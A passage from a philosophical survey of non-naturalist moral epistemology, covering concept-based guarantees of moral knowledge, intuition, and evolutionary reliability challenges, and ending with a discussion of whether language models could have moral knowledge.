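Hill also offers a reply on Huemer's behalf. Suppose another robot gets, again at random, a concept it expresses by "unterland", which applies to dry land below sea level. It might easily have got a concept of dry land at least one foot below sea level instead. Either way, a universal would have matched its concept, and the robot would have sorted pieces of land correctly. So even though the robot has this concept by luck, its beliefs about unterland, given the concept, are not true by luck.

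The reply is convincing about unterland because it doesn't matter which of the two concepts the robot has, but in morality it matters a great deal. Hill describes two robots, one with a utilitarian concept of wrongness and one with a Kantian concept, watching someone kill an unwilling donor whose organs will save two people. The Kantian robot calls this wrong and the utilitarian robot denies it. If each concept has its own universal, both robots are right and they aren't disagreeing. A third robot, which thinks it good to dominate others, would also be right. Huemer criticises rival theories for failing to make sense of moral disagreement and error, so he can't comfortably accept these results.

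Hill concludes that goodness must "carve at the joints", meaning that it marks a real division in the world, while most of the universals that resemble it do not. But then it is luck again if our concept matches the universal that does. He thinks a theist who reduces morality to something else can explain the match. If being wrong is being contrary to God's commands, as Robert Adams holds, God could have designed human psychology so that our intuitions fit those commands. Robust non-naturalists can't use this explanation, because they think that wrongness has no effects and doesn't depend on anyone's will.

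### Formal and authoritative normativity

A non-naturalist wants wrongness to have authority over how people live, as well as to mark a real division in the world. Being an electron marks a real division, but it doesn't determine how anyone should live.

In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) contrast authoritative normativity with the "merely formal" normativity of board games and social clubs. Authoritative normativity, if it exists, settles what people really and truly should do. Any standard that people can meet or violate has formal normativity. Moving a rook diagonally is incorrect in chess, but a parent who is losing on purpose to a small child may have every reason to do it.

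A rule can apply to people regardless of what they want and still lack this authority. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that, under the rules of etiquette, people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person even if they think the custom is silly. Non-naturalists believe that the wrongness of cruelty is different, and that someone who dismisses it as they might dismiss etiquette is making a serious mistake.

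Werner (2018), in *Why conceptual competence won't help the non-naturalist epistemologist*, uses this difference against any attempt to derive moral knowledge from our competence with moral concepts. To succeed, such an attempt has to meet three conditions:

- Non-Accidentality: it is no accident that our justified moral beliefs match the facts they are about.
- Content Success: our moral beliefs are about authoritative normativity, not just about some standard or other.
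- Overlap: the beliefs that meet the first condition also meet the second.

Without Overlap, a theory could meet the other two conditions and still fail. Competence might make us reliable about what violates a certain code, but any true beliefs we had about what we really should do could still be true only by luck.

### Lucy and Carol

Werner tests Huemer's theory with two imagined people, Lucy and Carol, whose concepts of badness are equally adequate by Huemer's standards, though Lucy's applies to lying and Carol's doesn't. Neither woman contradicts herself, confuses badness with anything else or hesitates over cases. By Huemer's theory, Lucy grasps one universal, which we can call bad-L, and Carol grasps another, bad-C.

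Lucy believes that lying is bad, and her belief is true because lying is bad-L. Carol believes that lying is not bad, and her belief is true because lying is not bad-C. Both beliefs come from adequate understanding, so neither is true by accident.

Suppose Carol is wondering whether to lie to a friend. If bad-L is the property that really counts against acts, her belief that lying isn't bad is true, justified and reliable, but it is no guide to what she should do. She can't discover this by examining her concept, because the concept isn't defective. If bad-C is the property that really counts against acts, Lucy is in the same position, and she feels guilty about lies that nothing really counts against.

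The example doesn't depend on lying being controversial. Consistency, clarity and determinacy are requirements on how well organised a concept is, and they don't restrict what it applies to. We could equally describe a third person whose concept of badness meets these requirements but leaves out torture for amusement.

### The dilemma

Huemer might reply that a concept isn't a concept of *badness* unless it refers to something with authority. This would answer the worry about content, but it would also remove the reason for thinking that an adequate concept must refer. Universals are plentiful enough that every consistent way of sorting acts has its own, but these universals can't all have authority. If bad-L and bad-C both had final authority over what counts against lying, it would follow both that something counts against lying and that nothing does.

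On this stricter view, at most one of the two women has a true belief about lying. The other may refer to nothing, or both may refer to the same property, with one of them misapplying her concept. Either way, the mistaken one is as consistent, clear and determinate as the other, and her competence did not prevent her mistake.

The whole strategy faces a dilemma. If it is easy for moral concepts to refer, competent people's moral beliefs are reliably true but may not be about anything binding. If moral concepts refer only to what is binding, competent people may be wrong about it. A non-naturalist can use this strategy to meet Non-Accidentality or Content Success, but has no reason to expect the same beliefs to meet both.

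Someone could avoid the dilemma by denying that there is any authority beyond formal standards, or by saying that our own attitudes give a standard its authority. Both views are reasonable, but robust non-naturalists reject them. Bealer could reply that Lucy or Carol must lack determinate possession, but, as with other stable disagreements, we would have to know the truth about lying to say which of them does.

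The theories of reference divide along the same lines. If verdicts help to fix reference, as the Schroeters hold, Lucy's tradition and Carol's could each be right about its own property. Wedgwood's theory requires "ought" to refer to something authoritative, so it allows that people like Anya could follow his rule for the word perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything.

### Why be moral rather than schmoral?

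Cuneo and Shafer-Landau may seem to have a better answer, since they hold that a system counts as a morality for beings like us only if it includes the fixed points. On their view, a system that permits killing for recreation is schmorality rather than a rival morality.

Imagine people who live by such a system. They call some acts "schmrong", feel guilty about schmrong acts and punish one another for them. They understand our word "wrong" and agree that killing for recreation is wrong, just as someone who never plays chess can agree that rooks don't move diagonally. But killing for recreation isn't schmrong, and they ask why they should avoid what is wrong rather than what is schmrong. If we answer that doing otherwise would be wrong, they will agree, but reply that it wouldn't be schmrong.

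The schmorality objection is that schmorality has conceptual truths of its own, which its followers know as reliably as we know ours. This doesn't show that the fixed points are false, or that they aren't conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can set aside the question of which concepts have authority as long as they only want to explain how we know what is *morally* wrong. But non-naturalists also want to know that morality is authoritative, and the evolutionary argument applies again here, because natural selection might have given us schmoral concepts instead.

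Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual truths, evolution, and reliability about authoritative normativity*, reaches a similar verdict by distinguishing extension-revealing concepts from authority-revealing ones. People who grasp an extension-revealing concept, such as "vixen", can tell what it applies to. Grasping an authority-revealing concept, such as "what I really and truly should do", makes it plain that whatever it applies to is binding, but not which acts those are. Plunkett doubts that moral concepts are extension-revealing in the way Cuneo and Shafer-Landau need, and thinks there is a trade-off between the two features. He therefore restates the reliability challenge so that it concerns authoritative facts in ethics instead of moral facts. He thinks the same problems affect conceptual explanations of our reliability in epistemology, law and politics, so they would also affect Kyriacou's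 epistemic fixed points.

Wrong-plus, the concept with a built-in verdict about ignoring pain, would avoid the trade-off by having both virtues, but only if ignoring the pain really does merit disapproval.

### Eklund's alternative concepts

So far we have used "should" and "authority" to ask which moral concept is the right one. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks the same question about those concepts. *Reply to Critics* connects the book's main themes with conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving our concepts.

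Suppose I know that I ought to keep a promise, but also that I ought\* to break it, where *ought\** is another concept much like *ought*. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund, 2026) uses a conflict of this form to introduce the problem. Perhaps another community uses *ought\** to settle deliberation, just as we use *ought*. Our claim that we ought to keep promises in such cases is true, and so is their claim that they ought\* to break them. Which community has got it right?

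The problem is most serious for what Eklund calls ardent realism. According to Drake's review of the book (2020), the thought behind that view is that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. An ardent realist wants to say that one of the two communities is living as reality favours and the other isn't. But this is hard to put into words, because "we ought to use *ought*" and "we ought\* to use *ought\**" may well both be true. A new word such as "authoritative" doesn't help unless we can rule out an equally good "authoritative\*".

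Boghossian replies that anyone who asks which concepts we *ought* to use already treats the "ought" in that question as privileged. If no "ought" were privileged, the question would have no special importance, and we would have no reason to worry about Eklund's problem.

This is a fair point about how we deliberate. We can't set aside all our normative concepts and then choose among them, and we do nothing wrong by deliberating with the ones we have. But the other community could give the same reply using *ought\**, and by their standards it would be just as good. Boghossian's point entitles us to treat our "ought" as privileged, but it doesn't explain how we came to have the privileged concept. It also doesn't make us reliable about what we ought to do, and he wouldn't expect it to, since he argues that understanding doesn't settle such questions.

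### If normative role fixes reference

Eklund suggests that ardent realists should rule out such pairs of concepts with a theory of reference he calls referential normativity. On this theory, the role a normative concept plays in thought and action is enough to determine what it applies to. If *ought\** plays the same role as *ought*, the two apply to the same acts, and one community or the other is mistaken about promises.

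If this is right, then if Lucy and Carol both use "bad" to guide choices and criticise people, they are talking about the same property and really do disagree about lying. It also follows that people who live by schmorality as we live by morality have false beliefs about morality, rather than correct beliefs about a different standard. So does the anti-moralist who condemns people for stopping recreational killers.

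A non-naturalist who accepts referential normativity loses the guarantee of reliability. If people on both sides of every moral disagreement share the same concept, having the concept can't be what makes one side right. This is the second horn of Werner's dilemma, where our beliefs are about the right thing but competence doesn't ensure that they are true. The same would happen if some properties attracted reference because they mark real divisions in the world, an idea known as reference magnetism. Lucy and Carol would both refer to the magnetic property, and at least one of them would be wrong about it.

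McPherson (2018) argues in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that letting a concept's role fix its extension does nothing to secure ardent realism. If the role of "ought" always picked out whatever helps groups to cooperate, for example, every community would refer to the same property, but it would not follow that reality favours cooperation. McPherson also thinks that ardent realists can answer Eklund's main challenge without this theory of reference.

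Another community might have a concept that guides action much as *ought* does, except that loyalty overrides it in wartime. Since its role in guiding action is different, it could refer to something different. We would then want to know why our concept's role, rather than theirs, picks out what has authority.

*Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), a review of Eklund's book in the *Philosophical Review*, recommends that ardent realists focus on how we experience normativity, as having an inherent authority to guide us, rather than on a concept's practical role. This will appeal to people who trust intuition, since cruelty strikes most of us as something we *must not* do, not merely as something with a certain property. But Uggles presumably feel the same way about letting a Huggle go unharmed. Experiences of authority might therefore explain what makes a thought normative, but they are less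 helpful in showing whose normative thoughts are correct.

### Making reference depend on knowledge

In his later work on how thoughts come to be about non-natural properties, Werner gives up the assumption that we can explain reference first and knowledge afterwards. He begins with why reference to such properties is hard to explain. His thoughts about his cat, Zooey, are about Zooey partly because Zooey often causes them. If wrongness causes nothing, it can't be connected to anyone's thoughts in that way.

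On another theory, a concept is about whatever it evolved to help us deal with. This is more promising, because a concept can have an evolutionary function without being about something with causal powers. Concepts of addition and division, for instance, help creatures reason. But the most likely function of moral concepts is to coordinate people's behaviour in ways that help them survive and reproduce, and having that effect is a natural property. Werner adds that even if non-natural wrongness happened to belong to exactly the same acts, our concept would still be about the natural property.

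He recommends adapting Imogen Dickie's theory, on which justification determines reference. Roughly, a group of beliefs is about whichever thing their justification non-accidentally leads them to match. I can think about a cup on the table because looking at it lets me form beliefs that will match that cup, and not some other object, unless something odd happens. Likewise, if some way of forming moral beliefs produces beliefs that non-accidentally match the facts about wrongness, those beliefs are about wrongness.

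On this theory, the problem of knowledge and the problem of reference are the same problem, and a complete moral epistemology would solve both. In a sense the theory restores a guarantee, since nobody could think about wrongness without some way of getting it right. But this guarantee can't serve the purpose for which Huemer or Cuneo and Shafer-Landau wanted one. We would refer to wrongness *because* we had a reliable way of finding out about it, so our competence with "wrong" could not explain why that way is reliable. If non-naturalists can't find an explanation of moral knowledge that doesn't start from competence, they will also have to doubt whether anyone has ever thought about wrongness as they conceive of it.

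## Self-evidence and intuition without a guarantee from understanding

If even a full grasp of the concept *wrong* does not guarantee reliable intuitions about basic moral principles, a non-naturalist still has to explain what justifies people in believing that cruelty is wrong. The non-naturalist also has to answer Field's question of why such beliefs match the moral facts, and answering one question may not help answer the other. Theories of self-evidence and intuition mostly address justification. Explanations of reliability instead appeal chiefly to evolution and to the necessity of moral truths.

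### Audi's adequate understanding

Earlier intuitionists tended to say that anyone who properly understood a self-evident moral truth would have to accept it. This was hard to believe, because able philosophers who seemed to understand the supposed truths rejected them. Audi's definition, which Stratton-Lake quotes, requires less. A self-evident proposition is a truth that meets two conditions:

- adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it; and
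- anyone who believes it on the basis of adequately understanding it knows it.

In his 2003 book *Moral Realism*, Shafer-Landau similarly calls a proposition self-evident if adequately understanding it, and attending to it alone, is enough to justify believing it. He applies this to general principles, such as the one about taking pleasure in another's pain. For beliefs about particular acts, he appeals instead to the reliability of the process that produces those beliefs.

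Audi (2018), in *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, argues that adequate understanding, the kind that justifies belief, requires more than basic comprehension of a sentence and has several dimensions. It may take reflection, thinking about particular cases and drawing inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral a priorism reports his example, the claim that a child can be borne by its grandmother. People who know what every word means may think this is false. But in the story of Oedipus, Jocasta has children with her own son, so she is both their mother and their father's mother. Someone who thinks of such a case can see that the claim is true without checking whether it has ever happened.

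Similarly, a person who adequately understands the amusement principle can tell that it covers a bully who tortures for fun but not a dentist. On Audi's view, this person has a justification for believing the principle, even if some theory keeps them from believing it. They don't need a definition of "wrong" that mentions pain, so the principle can be synthetic in the definitional sense. They also don't need to recognise that the principle is self-evident, which would require a concept few people have.

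Jocasta's case settles the question about grandmothers because anyone can work out how she is related to her children. But a case of torture for fun supports the amusement principle only if one already judges that the torture is wrong. Adequate understanding brings the case to mind, but that judgment has to come from something else.

Audi's definition also doesn't answer Field. It counts only true propositions as self-evident, so if the amusement principle is self-evident, it is true. But it is just as hard to explain how people could tell which principles are self-evident as it is to explain how they could tell which are true.

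### Whether the understanding or the seeming justifies

Stratton-Lake accepted Audi's account for some time but later found it odd. If we ask people why they believe that pleasure is better than agony, "because I understand it" would be a surprising answer. He traces the oddity to two claims. The first is that whatever justifies a belief in a synthetic proposition must be evidence for it, meaning that it makes the proposition more likely to be true. The second is that understanding a proposition is not evidence for it, except in a few special cases such as "I understand this proposition". So understanding cannot justify belief in synthetic moral principles.

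Stratton-Lake calls a proposition synthetic if it is not true simply in virtue of its meaning. He allows that understanding may justify belief in analytic propositions, because their meaning makes them true and anyone who understands them grasps that meaning. This exception relies on truth by meaning alone, which Quine and Boghossian reject. If they are right, Stratton-Lake needs another reason to think that understanding can justify the belief that all vixens are female. Audi could then ask whether that reason also applies to the amusement principle.

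Stratton-Lake thinks the principle's *seeming* true is what justifies the belief. Audi used to treat intuitions as a kind of belief, but then they couldn't provide this justification, since a belief can't justify itself. His earlier view would also leave out intuitions that people reject. For example, it seems to Stratton-Lake that if someone is permitted to do something, it is at least somewhat wrong to try to stop them. He rejects this because footballers are permitted to try to score and defenders are permitted to try to stop them. He therefore adopts Bealer's view that intuitions are seemings and compares them to the way things look. An object's looking blue can justify the belief that it is blue, unless one has reason to distrust the appearance.

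He then replaces "adequate understanding" in Audi's definition with "a clear intuition", and concludes that intuitionists should give up the word "self-evident". On this definition, the word would only pick out truths for which an intuition provides enough justification for knowledge. He would count the claim about pleasure and agony among these truths, but not his verdict that it is right to pull the lever in a standard trolley case. *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence* likewise offers seemings as an alternative to Audi's approach. Audi now partly agrees with his critics, accepting that some intuitions are seemings and that these can justify beliefs.

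Understanding still plays a role in Stratton-Lake's theory. He imagines a brain implant that makes a proposition seem true to someone who understands it poorly. He thinks this person has no more reason to believe it than before, so a seeming supports belief as it usually would only if better understanding helps to explain it. Chudnoff (2012), in *Is Intuition Based On Understanding?*, challenges the common view that intuitions justify beliefs because they rest on understanding. Chudnoff argues that some intuitions justify beliefs even though we have no compelling reason to think they do so because of understanding.

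The implant case is awkward for a non-naturalist. If a seeming loses its force when it has the wrong sort of cause, we have to ask what caused our moral seemings. Natural selection and upbringing may be more like the implant than like better understanding. Stratton-Lake's theory is about justification, but people might lose that justification if they learned that their moral seemings had nothing to do with moral truth.

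### Boghossian's break with Sosa

Boghossian (2016), in *Intuitions and the Understanding*, sets out and rejects Ernest Sosa's theory of intuition. According to Sosa, an intuition is an attraction to assent to a proposition, based only on understanding it. On his view, if the attraction comes from a reliable competence with the concepts, that competence both justifies the belief and explains why it is likely to be true.

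Boghossian has doubts about each part. We can ask whether an attraction to assent is reasonable, so it seems to need its own justification, and justification can't begin with something that needs justifying. The way a thing looks is not reasonable or unreasonable, so it is a better starting point. He also thinks we can learn less from understanding alone than Sosa supposes. A person can have the concept *red* without *green*, or *green* without *red*, so neither concept contains the information that nothing is both red and green all over. Having both concepts is only having each of them, so he concludes that we need some further insight to know that the colours exclude each other. This is too quick, since two concepts together might allow a comparison that neither allows alone. He has a stronger case in ethics, where he can rely on his argument that moral principles are synthetic. He cites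 Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Something is badly wrong with a person who has that preference, but they may understand perfectly well what they prefer.

In his later work, Boghossian therefore separates self-evident propositions, which understanding alone can justify, from intuitive ones, which must also strike a person as true. The amusement principle is intuitive in this sense. He once thought intuitions too obscure to rely on and turned to understanding to avoid them. He now thinks that even theories based on understanding need intuitions to cover claims that people can't infer from a definition.

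Boghossian argues that seemings can justify beliefs because if we could not start from how things seem to us, we could not start anywhere. Some intuitions strongly justify a claim because the claim seems *obviously* true, like something any competent and rational person would accept without evidence. This is how one intuition about a case involving sheep and poodles can overturn a definition of knowledge that philosophers had long accepted.

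On this theory, even Lenman's Uggles, to whom it seems obvious that skilful torturers are admirable, have some justification for believing it, at least until they find a reason for doubt. Williamson raises the same kind of worry about bigots. Boghossian replies that bias can also distort vision, yet nobody concludes that seeing something gives us no reason to believe it. This is a good reply about justification, but it doesn't show that moral intuition is reliable. We have an independent account of how the eye usually gets things right, and we have no such account for moral intuition.

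Boghossian treats that as a separate problem and takes it seriously, because evidence that a source is unreliable can undermine the justification it gives. He suggests explaining separately why we have certain concepts and make judgements with them, and why those judgements are reliable. With logic, for example, it was presumably useful to our ancestors to think about what follows from what, and more useful to do so correctly. He claims only that such an explanation is possible, which is enough to answer a critic who says it is impossible.

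The second part is difficult to extend to morality. Someone who reasons badly about which cave the lion is in may get eaten. But if wrongness has no effects, a false belief about it does no harm merely by being false. Moral beliefs could have helped our ancestors by making them cooperate, whether or not the beliefs were true. Boghossian adds elsewhere that intuition does not respond causally to our surroundings, so if it suits any propositions, it suits those that are true whatever our surroundings are like. This explains why nobody can intuit where the President is, but not why anyone can intuit what is wrong.

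### Looking for seemings and not finding them

Williamson reports that he finds no seemings in himself, only inclinations to believe. This is a particular problem for Boghossian, who thinks that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer's consciousness. Boghossian can't postulate unconscious seemings, because on his view a seeming that nobody could notice would not justify anything.

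Boghossian answers that some conscious states are easy to miss unless one knows what to look for. Moore observed that when we try to attend to our sensation of blue, we seem to find only the blue, though we can pick out the sensation if we look carefully. Boghossian also contrasts ordinary intuitions with those of Norman, a clairvoyant whom Laurence BonJour invented. Norman suddenly feels inclined to believe that the President is in New York and has no idea why. But our inclination to say that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a trolley feels like a response to the act's seeming wrong.

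His other argument is that something can still seem true after we lose the inclination to believe it. Once we learn that two lines are the same length, we usually lose any inclination to judge that they differ, but they still look different. Similarly, the faulty principle about sets still seems true to people who know it is false. If inclinations normally disappear in such cases, what remains must be something else. Williamson can reply that the inclination to believe the principle is unusually persistent. Boghossian admits that a few inclinations are, such as the inclination to believe in an external world, so the argument isn't conclusive.

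Wright doubts that introspection will settle whether moral beliefs rest on a special kind of mental state. He thinks it matters more how the mind gets moral questions right at all. Williamson has to explain this too if he agrees that we know torturing the innocent for pleasure is wrong, because an inclination to judge is no easier to connect with non-causal facts than a seeming is.

### Which appeal is more mysterious

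Critics of intuition often call it mysterious. Wright locates the mystery in the gap that Boghossian leaves between the concept *wrong*, which contains no moral verdicts, and wrongness itself. A similar gap separates our everyday concept of water from its chemical nature, but chemistry explains the features by which people already recognised water, such as being clear and falling as rain. If Boghossian is right, the concept *wrong* gives us no such features to start from, so it is unclear what investigating the nature of wrongness would involve.

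Wright adds that the mystery arises only if one accepts both that basic moral concepts are neutral about what they apply to and that we have moral knowledge. Robust non-naturalists who want to avoid scepticism can't give up the second claim. This gives them a motive to resist Boghossian's argument, as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do, but not a reason to think it fails.

*Abducting the a priori* (Teixeira, 2023) argues that appeals to understanding explain a priori knowledge no better than appeals to intuition do. To know that "grass is green" is true, a person has to know what it means and also that grass is green. Defenders of understanding say that for a priori truths, knowing the meaning is enough. But knowing what "nothing can be red and green all over" means does not seem to be the same as knowing that nothing can be red and green all over. If meaning alone does not make the sentence true,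 it is puzzling how grasping its meaning could reveal that it is true.

Teixeira then examines Boghossian's earlier theory of logical knowledge, which held that people may follow certain basic rules of inference without defending them, because nobody could even question those rules without using them. According to Teixeira, this theory relies on the fact that we can't coherently doubt the rules, and a believer in intuition could say the same. But being unable to coherently doubt something isn't enough to justify believing it. Suppose that after a strange dream someone comes to believe a theorem far beyond their abilities, and that nobody could coherently doubt it. They would not be justified, and Teixeira suggests that this is because they can't *see* that the theorem is true.

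The argument makes the charge of mystery less damaging to intuition, but it doesn't explain how intuition works, and Teixeira doesn't claim that it does. It also concerns justification rather than reliability. The way "and" gets its reference could still explain why our inferences with it are reliable, but replacing understanding with intuition doesn't explain why our judgments about what is wrong would be reliable.

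### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch offers an explanation of reliability that doesn't depend on moral concepts. When two things match and neither affects the other, something else may account for both, as when two clocks agree because the same person set them. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch argues that survival plays this part for our normative beliefs and the normative facts:

1. Natural selection favoured evaluative beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
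2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. Beliefs that led people to promote survival therefore tended to recommend something good, so they tended to be roughly true.

For example, parents who thought they had reason to feed their children raised more of them. If the children's survival is good, those parents were right. Selection was pushing people towards something that happens to be good, though its goodness didn't cause the belief. Our ancestors could then have improved on these early beliefs by reasoning. Enoch accepts that some luck may remain, since selection might have pushed people towards something worthless, but he thinks this is much less luck than countless separate beliefs would need to all fit the facts by chance.

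The main objection is that the second premise, that survival is good, is itself evaluative. If selection shaped our values, it surely shaped our belief in that premise. Street calls answers of this kind question-begging because they rely on the beliefs that are in doubt.

Enoch can answer that Field lets believers rely on their beliefs while they look for an explanation, so an explanation of moral reliability may use a moral fact. This seems right, so the charge of circularity doesn't defeat Enoch's explanation as an explanation.

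But such explanations are too easy to construct. Suppose that hurting Huggles helped the ancestors of the Uggles survive by keeping their groups together. Lenman's philosopher Ugwood could say that hurting Huggles is at least somewhat good, and that selection therefore led Uggles towards the truth. His explanation has the same form as Enoch's, and his premise seems just as obvious to him. Research on the eye, by contrast, could have shown that vision misleads us, and it has done so for some illusions.

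Enoch's explanation also fits some beliefs, such as the belief that we should protect our children, better than others. Selection may equally have favoured indifference to strangers, or pleasure in an enemy's pain, where these helped one group to outlive another. To explain why we are right about cruelty to outsiders, Enoch has to rely on later reasoning to correct such attitudes.

### Trust without an explanation

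We can also defend trusting moral intuitions without first explaining what makes them reliable, just as sailors had good reason to trust the compass long before anyone knew why it pointed north. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau make the case for relying on moral intuitions in *Trusting Moral Intuitions* (2020).

Any such defence is weakened because we can check a moral intuition only against other moral intuitions, or against theories that rest on them, whereas sailors could check the compass against the stars and the coastline. Any agreement we find may again be due to a shared culture or evolutionary history. So even if we are entitled to trust our intuitions, Field can still ask why they should fit facts that had no part in producing them.

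### Clarke-Doane on necessary truths and stable beliefs

Justin Clarke-Doane questions whether Field's challenge leaves anything to explain. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), he considers two ways a true belief might fail to be properly connected with the facts. It might not be *sensitive*, meaning we would still have held it if it had been false, or it might not be *safe*, meaning we could easily have had a false belief on the matter. He argues that evidence about the origins of our beliefs undermines them only if it gives us reason to doubt that they are sensitive or safe.

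If the amusement principle is necessary, it couldn't have been false. On the usual account of counterfactuals, any claim about what we would have believed if it had been false is then trivially true, so our belief in it is trivially sensitive. Since the principle could not have varied, whether our belief is safe depends on whether we could easily have believed something else. If natural selection made it almost inevitable that creatures like us would condemn such cruelty, we could not easily have believed otherwise, and our belief is safe. An evolutionary explanation of a moral belief might therefore help to *defend* it by showing how stable it is.

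Like Enoch's explanation, this assumes a moral truth, so it can't support a belief against someone who rejects that truth. Ugwood could say that his belief that torturers are admirable is just as stable and, if true, just as necessary.

The most serious objection is that a belief can be safe and sensitive and still match the facts by coincidence. Suppose a law of nature made everyone believe that some enormous number was prime, and it was. Neither the belief nor the fact could easily have been different. But if we learned that the law had nothing to do with arithmetic, we would want to check the number before going on believing it. Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke argue along these lines in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020) that people who think their moral beliefs neither explain nor are explained by the moral facts should give up those beliefs.

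Clarke-Doane could reply that the belief about the number was not really safe, because similar laws could easily have given us false beliefs about other numbers. This is reasonable, but it makes safety harder to establish in morality. The process that gave us our horror of cruelty to friends also left many people with a clear conscience about slavery. Moral beliefs on such matters have varied widely among people with the same biology, and an explanation would be most useful for these beliefs.

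### What replaces the guarantee

None of the alternatives guarantees, as the concept-based account was meant to, that anyone who fully understands the concept *wrong* will, in good conditions, have mostly true intuitions about what is wrong.

| Approach | What justifies the belief | Why the belief would match the facts | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi's self-evidence | Adequate understanding | No explanation | That the principle is true |
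| Seemings (Stratton-Lake, Boghossian) | The principle's seeming true | No explanation for moral principles | That seemings deserve trust until we find a reason for doubt |
| Enoch's third factor | Left to another theory | Selection favoured promoting survival, and survival is good | An evaluative truth |
| Clarke-Doane's argument | Left to another theory | The fact could not have differed, nor could the belief easily have | That the belief is true and stable |

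A non-naturalist can hold that seemings justify the belief that cruelty is wrong, and that Enoch's explanation keeps doubts about the belief's origins from undermining that justification. This position is coherent, and it may be enough for people who already trust their moral judgement. But it uses moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs, whereas the guarantee was supposed to start from what it is to have a concept.

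Enoch and Clarke-Doane both explain reliability by something particular to us. Enoch's explanation applies to creatures with values shaped by natural selection, and Clarke-Doane's applies to creatures whose beliefs could not easily have been different. Neither explanation gives any assurance of reliability to a thinker who has our moral concepts but a different history.

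## What moral knowledge artificial systems could have

A language model may be a thinker of this kind, if it is a thinker at all. Developers train it to predict human writing and then adjust it to give answers that people prefer. It uses the word "wrong" much as we do, but natural selection did not shape its values. If asked whether it is wrong to inflict extreme pain on a person just for one's own amusement, it will answer yes. Whether it *knows* that this is wrong depends partly on whether possessing moral concepts guarantees reliable intuitions about basic principles.

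### If the guarantee reaches basic principles

Suppose that understanding moral concepts does guarantee reliable intuitions about synthetic moral truths. Bealer explains determinate possession, which is having a concept without misunderstanding or gaps, in terms of what a thinker could settle in good enough cognitive conditions, without mentioning brains, childhood or evolution. The intuitions of a machine that determinately possessed the concept *wrong* would therefore deserve as much trust as those of a person who did. They might even deserve more, because the conditions include intelligence, memory and attention, and machines may come to surpass us in all three. If the machine disagreed with us about the trolley case, we couldn't dismiss its verdict just because a machine had reached it.

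It is harder to say whether any machine meets the condition. Bealer notes that we credit animals and small children with beliefs in a loose sense. We might credit a language model with the belief that cruelty is wrong only in that sense, which would not be enough for determinate possession. Bealer also holds that intuitions are conscious episodes, so a system that was never conscious would never have one. Strictly, he requires only that the thinker, or someone in qualitatively the same epistemic situation, *could* have the right intuitions. But a conscious being probably could not be in the same epistemic situation as something with no conscious states.

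If each new model were more capable than the last and they all gave the same verdict on the trolley case, their agreement would not establish determinate possession. The models learn from much the same body of writing, which could explain the agreement. Developers also change the training from one model to the next, but Bealer's test requires that the thinker's way of understanding the question stay the same while its intelligence improves.

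### Conceptual truths and derived conclusions

Even if the guarantee fails for basic moral principles, a machine could know whatever follows from moral concepts alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral a priorism, few philosophers deny that we can know a priori that all murder is wrong, or that we ought to do whatever it would be wrong not to do. A machine that understood these claims could know them a priori too.

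A machine could learn just by understanding "wrong" that torture for amusement is wrong, but only if this principle is one of the moral fixed points, the substantive moral claims that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau count as conceptual truths. If Evers and Streumer are right instead, the machine would learn only that torture for amusement is wrong if anything is.

A machine could also draw conclusions from principles that people supply. Suppose its designers give it the amusement principle, and it learns that a prison guard is giving a prisoner painful electric shocks for fun. It can infer that the guard is acting wrongly, and if it knows the principle and the facts, it knows this conclusion too. Such inferences could be very useful, since people often fail to notice what their principles imply. But they don't explain how the machine could know the principle.

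Some of this derived knowledge might even be a priori. Bealer considers whether relying on computers would undermine his thesis that philosophy is autonomous from science. He replies that the term "a priori" can legitimately cover knowledge from artificial reasoning devices, provided that someone has established a priori that their programs are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

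Language models do not meet this condition. Their developers learn how reliable they are by testing them, and regularly find mistakes. However, a language model can write out a proof that a much simpler program can check.

### Why a computer can check a theorem but not a basic moral principle

In 2026, AI systems proved open conjectures in mathematics, and computers checked the proofs. A proof checker such as Lean starts from axioms and definitions written in a formal language. It accepts a new line only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, or whether they understood it. If the checker is sound and the axioms are true, the theorem is true.

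A checker can handle moral arguments too. Given the amusement principle and a description of what the guard did, it would confirm that the guard's act is wrong. But it would be using the principle as an axiom, without testing it. Lenman's Uggles, who think they ought to torture Huggles, could enter their own principle as an axiom, and the checker would also confirm what follows from that.

No one can prove the amusement principle from premises that aren't moral. Suppose a proof starts from true descriptive premises, none of which contains the word "wrong", and concludes that every act of inflicting extreme pain for amusement is wrong. A logically valid proof remains valid if we replace one descriptive or moral predicate with another throughout. If we replace "wrong" with "done on Mars", the premises don't change, so they are still true, but the conclusion becomes that all such acts are done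 on Mars, which is false. The original proof therefore can't have been valid.

Adding a premise about the normative role of "wrong" doesn't help. Suppose the premise is that whatever is wrong merits moral disapproval. If we replace both "wrong" and "merits moral disapproval" with "done on Mars", the premise becomes the trivial truth that whatever is done on Mars is done on Mars, and the conclusion is still false. To block the replacement, the proof needs a premise that connects wrongness or disapproval with some descriptive feature, such as pain. That premise would be a substantive moral claim, and a checker couldn't determine whether it was true.

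Mathematics has the same limitation. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they don't settle the continuum hypothesis, and one can add either the hypothesis or its denial without contradiction. But mathematicians mostly agree about axioms and want to know what follows from them, so a checked proof usually answers their question. People who disagree about eating meat or the trolley case, however, often disagree about the principles themselves.

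A checker can also show that axioms are bad by confirming that they lead to a contradiction, as the faulty principle about sets does. Similarly, a machine could find that a moral code both requires and forbids the same act. This would rule out some codes, but perhaps not the Uggles' code, which may be consistent.

### Learning morality from human testimony

Children learn much of their morality from what other people tell them, and a machine might do the same. The writing used to train language models contains an enormous amount of moral testimony, and nearly all the testimony about torture for fun condemns it.

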